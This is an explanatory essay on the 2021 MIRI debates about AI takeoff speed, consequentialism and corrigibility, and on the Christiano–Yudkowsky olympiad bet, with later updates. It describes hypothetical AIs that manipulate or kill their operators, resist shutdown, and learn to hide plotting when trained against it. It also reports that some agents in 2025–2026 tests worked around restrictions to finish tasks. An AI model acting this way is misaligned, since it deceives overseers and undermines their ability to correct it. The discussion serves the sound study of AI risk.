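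Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. It would reason about how to reach a goal, but would not choose its own words to achieve one. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but said that the same program would become a dangerous planner if somebody gave it the real world as the hypothetical situation. Ngo then asked whether training could make an AI spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1 percent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

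Soares restated the argument in a document of 12 September, saying that the danger lies in the plan itself, regardless of what produced it. A plan that can force history towards a narrow target must keep working when circumstances change, so it needs ways of correcting its course. He compared it to a laser that has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its aims is like putting a mirror in its path, so people want the AI to overcome every disturbance except their own interventions. Yudkowsky liked the analogy because it showed why corrigibility works against good planning. He recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days inventing systems that would let somebody shut them down, and found a flaw in every one.

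Soares suspected that Ngo might accept all of this and still think people could save the world without a laser. That was a good guess, and it explains why Yudkowsky so often described consequentialism without changing Ngo's mind.

### What AI could do before it became dangerous

Ngo hoped that AI would become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining less driven by goals. An AI that had learned mainly by making predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to get what they want. He imagined one that did excellent experiments for a few days but lost track of its purpose after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work that long. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. A further tenfold increase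 would have surprised Ngo a little, but not Yudkowsky.

Despite his general pessimism, Yudkowsky thought that people might well be able to build a superhuman theorem-prover with no goals in the outside world. He would have made building one his first priority if a proof could save everyone, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He considered science more dangerous than mathematics because it requires forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments, and because people have to judge the results.

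Ngo also argued that human ambition comes from evolution, not from intelligence as such. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because their ancestors gained from taking over the tribe. He also thought that, since evolution had done little to adapt human brains to science, an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than an AI equally good at seizing power. He added that children have to relearn nearly everything their parents knew because so little knowledge fits into the genes, and that this had made people better at novel tasks. Neural networks do not have the same restriction.

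Yudkowsky accepted this last point but drew a different lesson from human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who could make flint axes and outwit rivals, and the same genes turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. If selection for a few narrow skills once produced general ability by accident, he argued, training could do so again.

They disagreed about obedience for similar reasons. Ngo thought that an AI could acquire obedience as a goal as easily as an interest in paperclips, and that enough training data might make that obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that training an AI hard on a target instils whatever happened to accompany the target. He also thought that rules work badly in a complicated world, and that this is why books of regulations are so unwieldy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, commented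 afterwards that people put up with the lower competence of rule-followers because rule-followers are easier to trust.

All of these replies supported Ngo's proposal, made near the start, that the pivotal act could be to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky said this would need extreme levels of alignment, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that anybody who could align such an AI should first use the same skill on a safer pivotal act. Ngo answered, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end."

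One of Ngo's main reasons for optimism was that AI could speed up alignment research before it became dangerous, so people would never have to align the most powerful systems without AI's help. Whether it could was close to a double crux, because Yudkowsky later said that many people were optimistic because they supposed less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and called this "a big ol' crux of mine". But they never chose a specific piece of alignment research to argue about. Ngo talked about theorem-proving because it was a clearer case, and Yudkowsky could not see what it implied about alignment. At the end of the first day, Ngo said he ought to think about which pivotal acts he would defend.

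Yudkowsky offered a possible crux of his own on 8 September. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins without doing anything dangerous. If designing nanomachines were not a different kind of problem, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3. He did not believe this, but he counted something similar among the more plausible miracles.

### Whether consequentialism predicts anything

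On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's suspicion that Yudkowsky was repeating a mistake from 2008, when he had relied on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and AI had since become capable without it. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He gave the analogy of a start-up that cannot hire enough programmers and fails long before it has to serve a million users; its failure is not evidence of what serving a million users is like. Ngo pointed out that such an argument becomes wrong once its author assumes that nothing else will intervene. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should learn to state that assumption aloud. He thought another surprise might well come before AGI, but that nobody had grounds to expect one that made alignment easier.

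Part of the disagreement was about the word "miracle". Yudkowsky meant any favourable event that his model did not predict, and he wanted people to prepare for one. Ngo had thought he meant something with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky put the chance of a miracle saving humanity at less than 10 percent, largely because people were so badly prepared to use one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how much they disagreed about AI cognition.

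Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky regarded as the mathematics behind consequentialism. In this theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent whose choices are inconsistent loses resources. For example, someone who swaps five apples for two oranges and then swaps the oranges for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Yudkowsky thought that training against such losses would push an AI towards the behaviour the theory describes, even if the AI never calculated a utility.

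Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky gave as examples that people want some things more than others and think some events more likely than others, and that someone whose business a regulation blocks will look for another way to make money. Ngo thought it was too easy to claim credit for predicting what everybody already knew. Yudkowsky compared this to dismissing evolutionary psychology because its prediction that people enjoy sex is common sense. He said that people have only two main examples of general optimizers, natural selection and human beings, and must reason from those as well as they can. Ngo replied that having so few examples made it even more worrying that the theory had made no new predictions about either.

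In a summary of 18 September, which appears in a follow-up log by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, Soares clarified that Yudkowsky's concept had to apply to the least capable system that could make a difference to the outcome, so it was not enough to claim that very intelligent systems act coherently. Ngo's demand for evidence therefore looks reasonable, because the everyday facts that Yudkowsky cited show that people weigh outcomes, but they do not show how strongly an AI just good enough to help with alignment would resist correction. Soares guessed, however, that Yudkowsky's confidence came less from the theory than from concrete scenarios, in which every plan strong enough to save the world seemed to need a frightening AI.

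Both men wanted to be more concrete and found it difficult. Yudkowsky offered a threshold for what he called powerful AI. The system would have to be able to make two strawberries that were identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He expected the first system that could do this to be capable of ending the world. Ngo thought the threshold was reasonable. By the end of the session, he understood Yudkowsky's position better but had not changed his own much, and he said the crux seemed to depend to a surprising extent on takeoff speed.

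### Ngo's own case

Ngo had spent most of the debate asking questions, so on 25 September he wrote down his own views. He observed that narrow systems had mastered chess, Go and protein folding, which people had expected to require much more general intelligence. He thought that AI would likewise surpass people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science before it reached the level that worried Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could readily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but not one designing nanomachines.

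Ngo saw a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more patterns from the real world, a system has to find abstractions and work out some parts from others, and it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, so he could not claim to have predicted their success.

He argued that the gap between chimpanzees and people did not require a sudden change in how brains think. The two kinds of brain are similar and diverged quite recently. Chimpanzees had no culture in which useful knowledge could accumulate, so there was little selection for using their intelligence to develop technology. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so later systems cannot gain much by acquiring it. Shulman replied that improving other skills might also bring steep gains. If each step of a hundred-step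 task has a 1 percent chance of error, the task succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises this to about 90 percent. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes added that predicting the world and influencing it may be more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are.

Yudkowsky said he had a detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked but would not publish it, because a correct list would help people build AGI. Ngo asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. MIRI had arranged the debate for publication, but the premise that might have explained Yudkowsky's confidence stayed private.

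Ngo expected most of the danger to come from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards while pursuing broad, long-term aims. He was more optimistic about rewarding AIs for doing well on bounded tasks, probably through human feedback. He thought open-ended training was a long way off, since feedback from the real world is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to create. Yudkowsky doubted that creating environments would delay anyone, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

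In the comments on government policy, Shulman changed Yudkowsky's mind about how much cooperation a worldwide ban on advanced AI would take. Yudkowsky had thought it would take cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. Shulman pointed out that all the leading chips depended on one supply chain, including a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky then allowed that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough, at least until other countries copied the supply chain.

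After his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo concluded that the risk from AI was higher than he had believed. He had estimated how much competent effort useful policies would require from governments, and he no longer thought his initial optimism was justified. Yet he found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism, which had taken up most of the discussion, less convincing than he had expected.

### Tallinn's pit

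Tallinn, writing a week before Ngo, thought the main crux was "the topology of the space of cognitive systems" (the shape of the space of possible minds) and what it implied about takeoff. In the log by Bensinger and colleagues, he pictured a pit of generality in that space. With Yudkowsky's help, he divided the descent into a slide, on which AI improves quickly, then an edge, then a fall to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would be over the edge, and did not rule out a much lower threshold. He thought the slide might take months or a couple of years, and that the fall would not take years.

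Tallinn described the opposing camp, which included Ngo and Christiano, as granting that the pit might exist but expecting a slow, untidy descent with many chances to steer. This explains how Ngo could agree that very powerful consequentialists would be dangerous and still reject the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo's proposal needed only a period when AI was already useful for alignment research but not yet that dangerous.

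Tallinn found much of Yudkowsky's view plausible but was puzzled that humans had stayed near the edge of the slope towards superintelligence for at least ten thousand generations. He argued that the slope could not be extremely steep, because natural selection would have favoured superintelligent minds that made more copies of themselves. He also noted that AI had taken decades to pass through the human range at board games. Yudkowsky considered this the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff, and cited the one game AlphaGo had lost to Lee Sedol.

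Tallinn also asked how an AI might begin to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky expected it to plot openly at first, before it understood that people would react. The operators would train the visible plotting away, or see it disappear, and think they had solved the problem, although the AI might only have learned to hide it.

### What later language models can settle

On 5 September Yudkowsky had said he suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning larger versions of GPT-3, would not be enough to produce a true AGI. He thought that GPT-3 had learned only shallow patterns and that it lacked a setting like the one that lets operators make MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, search further ahead. He expected the AI that killed everyone to have a similar setting.

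Developers have since changed more than the number of layers. By 2026 the leading language models were also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, and many could reason for longer about harder questions, which is roughly the kind of dial Yudkowsky described. His suspicion looks right if this extra training supplied something essential that larger text predictors would never have acquired. But the models may have already gained most of their ability by predicting text, with the extra training only making it easier to use. That would fit Ngo's continuous range better than Yudkowsky's shallow patterns. The success of the leading models cannot show which explanation is correct, because they combine both methods.

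Language models also work as agents that carry out programming and research tasks over many steps. Ngo imagined an AI that strayed from its task because nobody had trained it to persist, and that turned out to be a temporary stage. But developers deliberately trained models for longer tasks, so he may still be right that persistence depends on training.

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some agents worked around restrictions in order to finish a task. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this would happen, because a rule that blocks the goal is one more obstacle for a good search to get around. Ngo could answer that developers had rewarded finished tasks and could reward obedience instead. The agents may also have been imitating the ambition and deceit in the human writing they learned from. A more informative test would be whether agents with similar training become harder to correct as they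 get better at planning. Good behaviour alone would not refute Yudkowsky, since he predicted that operators would mistake hidden plotting for success.

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks from 14 September are easier to check. He said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held humanlike conversations, and companies now sell AI companions. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before anybody commercialised self-driving cars, though in November he weakened this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell rides in driverless taxis. Progress in mathematics cannot settle the disagreement because both men expected it. An AI that could make the strawberries might settle it, but if Yudkowsky was right, the first such AI could also end the world, so the result would come too late to be of use.

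## Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed, and the bet they found

Ngo left his last session with Yudkowsky thinking that much of their disagreement depended on takeoff speed. He had also asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read it in the Discord channel and typed his objections as he went. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had forecast AI progress by comparing computers with brains. In November they continued in LessWrong comments, where they found something to bet on. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten presents these exchanges as one conversation.

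### Christiano's claim

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts quotes a version in which he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Annual growth would therefore pass through about 9 percent and then 19 percent before reaching 100 percent. He thought AI that could produce 50 percent growth would probably arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 percent growth.

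A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out a borderline case in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The table shows the numbers, with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
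| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely meets Christiano's definition of slow. Two thirds of the increase comes in the fourth year. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano's reasons were mostly economic. He argued that if it was worth spending some sum on an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that would only transform the world, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He expected investors to notice such opportunities, so AI research would be crowded well before AI became dangerous. In a crowded field, people have already made the easy gains, and progress comes from many small improvements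 that add up fairly predictably. Large jumps happen where few people are working, and usually few people are working there because the results don't matter much. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

The best argument Christiano knew for a fast takeoff was that humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can.

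Christiano also argued that AI would take over AI research only when it could do the work at least as fast as people. Suppose AI's output doubles every year while people do the research. Once AI takes over, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. These times add up to 12 months, so even this explosion would take about a year. This was the fastest takeoff he found plausible, and he thought it unlikely because people and AI working together would probably make faster progress than AI alone.

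### Why Yudkowsky expected no such warning

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He agreed that every powerful system has a precursor. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was not quite critical. But he thought a precursor with 95 percent of the technology often has much less than 10 percent of the effect. Nobody could point to a company with 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or to a currency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions.

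He gave several reasons why AI might be similar. A system may perform badly because it lacks just one necessary idea. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait and act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could change its behaviour completely. Self-improvement also has a threshold, like the nuclear chain reaction he had described to Hanson, in which an average of 1.001 new neutrons per neutron instead of 0.999 leads to a very different outcome.

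Yudkowsky thought that even a very useful AI might hardly affect the economy, because governments would not let it. People could already design a vaccine in a day, but then had to wait for permission to sell it. Houses built by an AI would still need planning permission. He therefore thought it quite possible that a laboratory would have an AI capable of ending the world before regulators had approved a self-driving car based on the same technology.

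Christiano and Cotra replied that housing and medicine were the wrong industries to consider, because explosive growth would start with computer chips, factories, solar panels, mining equipment and research, where regulators interfere less. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own chips. Yudkowsky thought this use would soon reach its limit. But he agreed that if AI contributed heavily to every stage of making chips, and nothing else held production back, this would matter more to a FOOM than he usually assumed. He gave the example of chip production quadrupling from 2.5 percent of world output. Total output would rise by less than 10 percent, far too little for Christiano's test, but Yudkowsky said it would start to look like part of a FOOM.

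Yudkowsky had already raised a broader objection on 15 September, the day after he read the essay. He borrowed it from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that innovators succeed by believing in secrets, meaning discoverable truths that few people know yet. Christiano's forecast seemed to Yudkowsky to require that AGI involve no secrets, with every profitable path widely known and several companies already investing in it. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen, as it roughly had in chipmaking, but he objected to treating it as the default because many inventions had come from people working on something slightly different from what everyone else was investing in.

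### Examples that counted for only one side

Yudkowsky had said that people who accepted arguments like Christiano's were surprised by AlphaGo. Christiano said he had not been surprised, and calculated how far DeepMind had departed from the trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, each year since 1980. His first estimate put DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, five or six years ahead of schedule. He then repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year at that time, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on a lead of about ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

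This concession changed neither man's conclusion. Both agreed that few people had been working on Go. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field that had seen little investment, where individual programmers had set the records. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars, where nobody could pull so far ahead. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo a typical invention. Companies had been spending billions on better software, but no other team of that size was building a system like it, and he expected AGI to appear where there was a similar lack of competition.

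Discussing chess did not help either. Yudkowsky guessed that progress had sped up around Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, and again with DeepMind's systems, but he had no strong opinion about the trend. Christiano posted a list of yearly ratings, but its last entry included only the first neural-network programs, so it could not show how much such programs would improve.

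Christiano then suggested they settle what past technologies had been like before forecasting a future one. He expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, railways or solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said he could just as well have pointed to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano answered that their aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation was an industry by then. He added that even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and came from a country that accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that somebody could make the bomb look like business as usual too, by plotting destruction against the total cost of the industry.

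Christiano dated an invention from when it began to affect the economy, and Yudkowsky dated it from when it first worked. Christiano's method makes most of history look smooth because it leaves out the period when an invention is impressive but economically unimportant. The method is fair if AI must affect the economy before it can do great harm. Yudkowsky denied that it must, so more examples of gradual economic change could not persuade him.

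Cotra came closest to finding a crux when she asked what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. Yudkowsky said that this would be a very different world and would affect his views on takeoff. Intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had produced it simply by adding more of the same. He doubted that size was the main difference, because elephants have larger brains than people and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could. Christiano thought that size, or changes closely linked to size, explained most of the difference. Brains had been growing quickly in both primates and birds, which suggested to him that the important innovations came long before humans. They could not settle a question about events millions of years ago over chat, and Yudkowsky soon wrote that he was confused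 about the cruxes again.

Earlier in the same conversation, Cotra had restated the dispute as a question about how long a given AI would need to become vastly more capable with no human help. A weak system would never manage it, so its time is infinite. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time to drop suddenly from infinity to something short, whereas Christiano expected it to become finite while still very long and then shrink steadily. Christiano said she had probably identified the main disagreement, and guessed that the time might halve every year. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the two systems would be years apart, but Yudkowsky was not sure.

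### The search for a bet

Christiano joined the discussion because he wanted predictions on record. He objected to claims that events had vindicated Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky had not made a prediction beforehand, and he offered to bet on almost any subject. Yudkowsky replied that his confident beliefs were about what happens once AI is far more capable than people. Before that, he expected some trends to continue and others to break, but did not claim to know which.

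Christiano and Yudkowsky first considered betting on Codex, a programming assistant that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its income every year. Yudkowsky was briefly willing to bet against this, but he admitted that he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two. He also worried that competition might keep its income far below its real value. Christiano thought that slow adoption might hide jumps in what Codex could do, making the bet unfair to Yudkowsky.

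Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose its large profit margin and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no competing prediction. He said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the stock market, but that they would not learn much about takeoff from it.

A bet on economic growth looked more promising, because Christiano thought growth of 10 percent in a single year was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky did not. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only if the world ended first. Christiano later proposed odds of better than one in four that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. Those terms would have let Yudkowsky win, but only after more than two decades.

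Yudkowsky proposed his own test. If models like GPT stopped improving until somebody changed their architecture, he would take it as a sign that humans differ from other apes by more than brain size. Christiano asked what would count as a change, since OpenAI had already adjusted some details between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said those adjustments did not count. He refused to list the changes that would, for the same reason he gave Ngo, so they had no way to decide who had won.

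They also misjudged each other's forecasts. Yudkowsky listed three events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano agreed only about the doubling. He did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

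In November Yudkowsky suggested theorem-proving, because he thought the field might be waiting for a single missing idea. He said he would not be surprised at all by a series of startling results in 2023, followed by success at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school pupils solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. A group of researchers had challenged AI developers to win a gold medal there. Christiano put the chance of this happening by 2024 at about 1 percent, which he soon doubled, and by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent.

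A reader mentioned that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave about an 8 percent chance for 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was much too low and doubled it to at least 16 percent. Christiano then looked through old olympiad papers, noticed that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and raised his own figure to 8 percent. Both men reached their final numbers quickly, without deriving them from a model of takeoff.

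### What the bet was worth

Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The bet was on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8 percent and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16 percent. He also gave 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. Problem 6 would usually count as the hardest, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

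The winner would get credit in bits, a unit from information theory, instead of money. A forecaster earns one bit over a rival by giving twice as high a probability to what happens. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. A reader who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Without one, the reader's trust in Christiano would rise only from 50 to 52 percent.

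The bet was fair despite these unequal rewards, since each man thought he would gain from it on average. If 8 percent was right, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If 16 percent was right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05. At that rate, separating them by a single bit would have taken at least twenty similar bets. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred more bets. He also wished that Yudkowsky had held the more unusual opinion, but they had found nothing Yudkowsky considered very unlikely that they could check before the end of the world.

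One commenter thought that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be a serious overreaction, because neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied the olympiad carefully. Christiano largely agreed. He moved his remark about doubling to a footnote, where he said it would be reasonable not to change one's view much either way.

Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, the same size as the bit he promised Yudkowsky. He linked the result to takeoff because an early medal would suggest that progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to make and less on the slow growth of models. It would also suggest that he was too confident in his forecasts generally.

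Christiano also listed the bet's limits. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would reveal little about the nature of intelligence. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so it would not test extrapolation. Few people had invested in theorem-proving, so it would not test the main premises of *Takeoff speeds*: that crowded fields progress smoothly, and that investors pour money into valuable technology before it becomes dangerous. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a subject he had never worked on.

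If AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction but by less, though he didn't say how much. A silver or bronze medal would not change his view, since he had already put the chance of AI winning one at about 20 percent.

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI instead had three former medallists mark its answers. Both companies said their models had kept to the contestants' time limits. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores are hard to compare with human ones, because a company can run many attempts at once and submit only the best. He declined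 to comment on results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand.

A commenter under the bet reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved in favour of gold, "with Paul confirming", which meant Yudkowsky had won his bit.

Yudkowsky did not win on the hardest problem, because neither model solved Problem 6, which was combinatorics. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, an algebra problem that only five contestants solved. But Problem 3 that year was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under the exception in Christiano's rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof had also taken far longer than the contest allows.

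Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thought the gold medals were less informative than they appeared. Its article *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50, a rating only two other olympiad problems had received since 2000. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, exceptionally hard one. DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest in the spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 olympiad therefore had no problems between what AI could already solve and what was far beyond it.

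Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models had one chance to submit each proof, and all five proofs had no logical gaps, although no program can check a proof written in ordinary language. Otherwise the models mostly succeeded by trying the obvious approach. On the first problem they needed paragraphs of algebra to prove something a person could see from a diagram.

This fits the case for which Christiano had promised a smaller update, since AI won gold in one year out of four and left the hardest problem unsolved. But Epoch AI compared the result with what models could do a few months earlier, while the bet was about what Christiano had expected in early 2022. The medal could be hardly surprising by July 2025 and still count heavily against his forecast of 8 percent. In one record of other forecasters' predictions, the median year for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021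 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

The order of events fits Christiano's view better than the date does. He had written that he could imagine an AI winning bronze one year and silver or gold the next, depending on luck with the problems. AI scored at silver level in 2024 and won gold in 2025, without a sudden jump from failure to mastery. Yudkowsky's higher probability was closer to the truth, but he had not predicted any particular path. The winning models also differed from the specialised theorem-provers the two men had discussed. OpenAI said it had used general methods for training models to reason for longer, which makes the result better evidence about AI as a whole than Christiano's list suggested.

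### Takeoff by late 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one, so Christiano's test remains open. A four-year doubling that began in late 2026 would end in late 2030, and Yudkowsky would win only if explosive growth came first. The slow growth so far counts against neither of them, because both expected the economy to change little until AI was much more powerful. But it makes Christiano's prediction harder to fulfil if AGI is only a few years away, because earlier systems would have to spread through the whole economy in that time.

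Investment has gone much as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted that companies would spend enormous sums on AI, mainly in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said that investment in the trillions sounded close to impossible on his model. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, and several of them compete closely. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of competition, although a small group could still find something the others have missed.

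Some of Christiano's detailed forecasts did badly. If the income from programming assistants had doubled every year, as he guessed, it would have grown from $10 million in 2021 to $320 million in 2026, but by then they were earning billions. They improved gradually, through a series of products that people could use and compare, but much faster than he had guessed. Yudkowsky can claim little credit, because he had said that neither stagnation nor a huge leap would surprise him much. Nvidia kept its high profit margin as demand for its chips soared.

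METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a system can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown roughly exponentially for years, doubling every few months. One mathematician remarked after the olympiad that AI had begun to solve problems that take about an hour and a half just when one would expect from METR's graph. Christiano would expect a trend this regular. Yudkowsky's supporters had an answer in a 2021 discussion of GPT-3, where the writer Gwern Branwen argued that its error at predicting text had fallen along a smooth line, but that nobody had known from the line which new abilities would appear, or when. METR's measure is closer to practical usefulness than prediction error was, but it has the same weakness, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an AI that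 can improve itself without help.

AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming and a growing part of their research. This supports Christiano's prediction that AI would automate AI research gradually. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, so partial automation doesn't contradict him. By the formula 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work automated, automating a quarter of research makes it only a third faster. Any share a company reports is also hard to interpret, because AI may do the easiest parts first and leave people the parts that take longest.

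Cotra's version of the disagreement would be more useful to measure. Researchers could give an AI a fixed amount of computing power, let it work on improving AI systems without human help, and record how long it takes to match a year of human progress. If that time fell steadily across successive models, from decades to years to months, the result would fit Christiano's prediction. If one model made almost no progress alone and the next overtook human researchers within weeks, Yudkowsky would have been right about the threshold, and people would have very little time to respond.

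## Shah, Karnofsky and the disagreement about how to forecast

Shah and Yudkowsky talked on Discord on 6, 7 and 13 November 2021, and Soares, Ngo and others added comments. Their conversation is the last of the logs MIRI published. Shah agreed with more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo had. He accepted that plans powerful enough to change the world require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will build AI capable of it. But he thought such an AI might well end up with a good enough goal, even if nobody put much effort into alignment. He wanted to know why an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour.

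### Why alignment might fail to generalise

Yudkowsky answered with a story in which developers train a larger relative of MuZero on video games, text, puzzles and tasks for robots. It learns that people affect how its tasks turn out, much as it learned that enemies get in its way in Super Mario, and it starts to manipulate them. The developers recognise the warning sign but know only how to hide it, and meanwhile AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build. Shah could imagine all of this happening, though perhaps not so quickly, but he still wanted to know where the harmful goal had come from.

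His own example was an AI that learns to answer emails and social-media posts while users rate its replies. At that stage it is too weak to do much harm or to fool the users. Later somebody asks it to design nanomachines, a task unlike anything in its training. Shah saw no strong reason to expect its good behaviour either to carry over or to fail. Yudkowsky expected the planning ability to carry over and the corrigibility to fail. Shah replied with the car analogy from the Ngo debate, arguing that Yudkowsky would never accept that training robots only on blue cars guarantees that they will drive red ones badly.

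Soares explained the asymmetry by arguing that training constantly strengthens general methods of getting things done, because these methods have a simple structure and almost every task rewards them. Human values, he argued, are more complicated, and the tasks do not contain them. Shah replied that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that rating an AI's answers trains it on them fairly directly. Language models have since proved able to describe in detail what people want. This only partly supports Shah, because an AI can know what people value without pursuing it.

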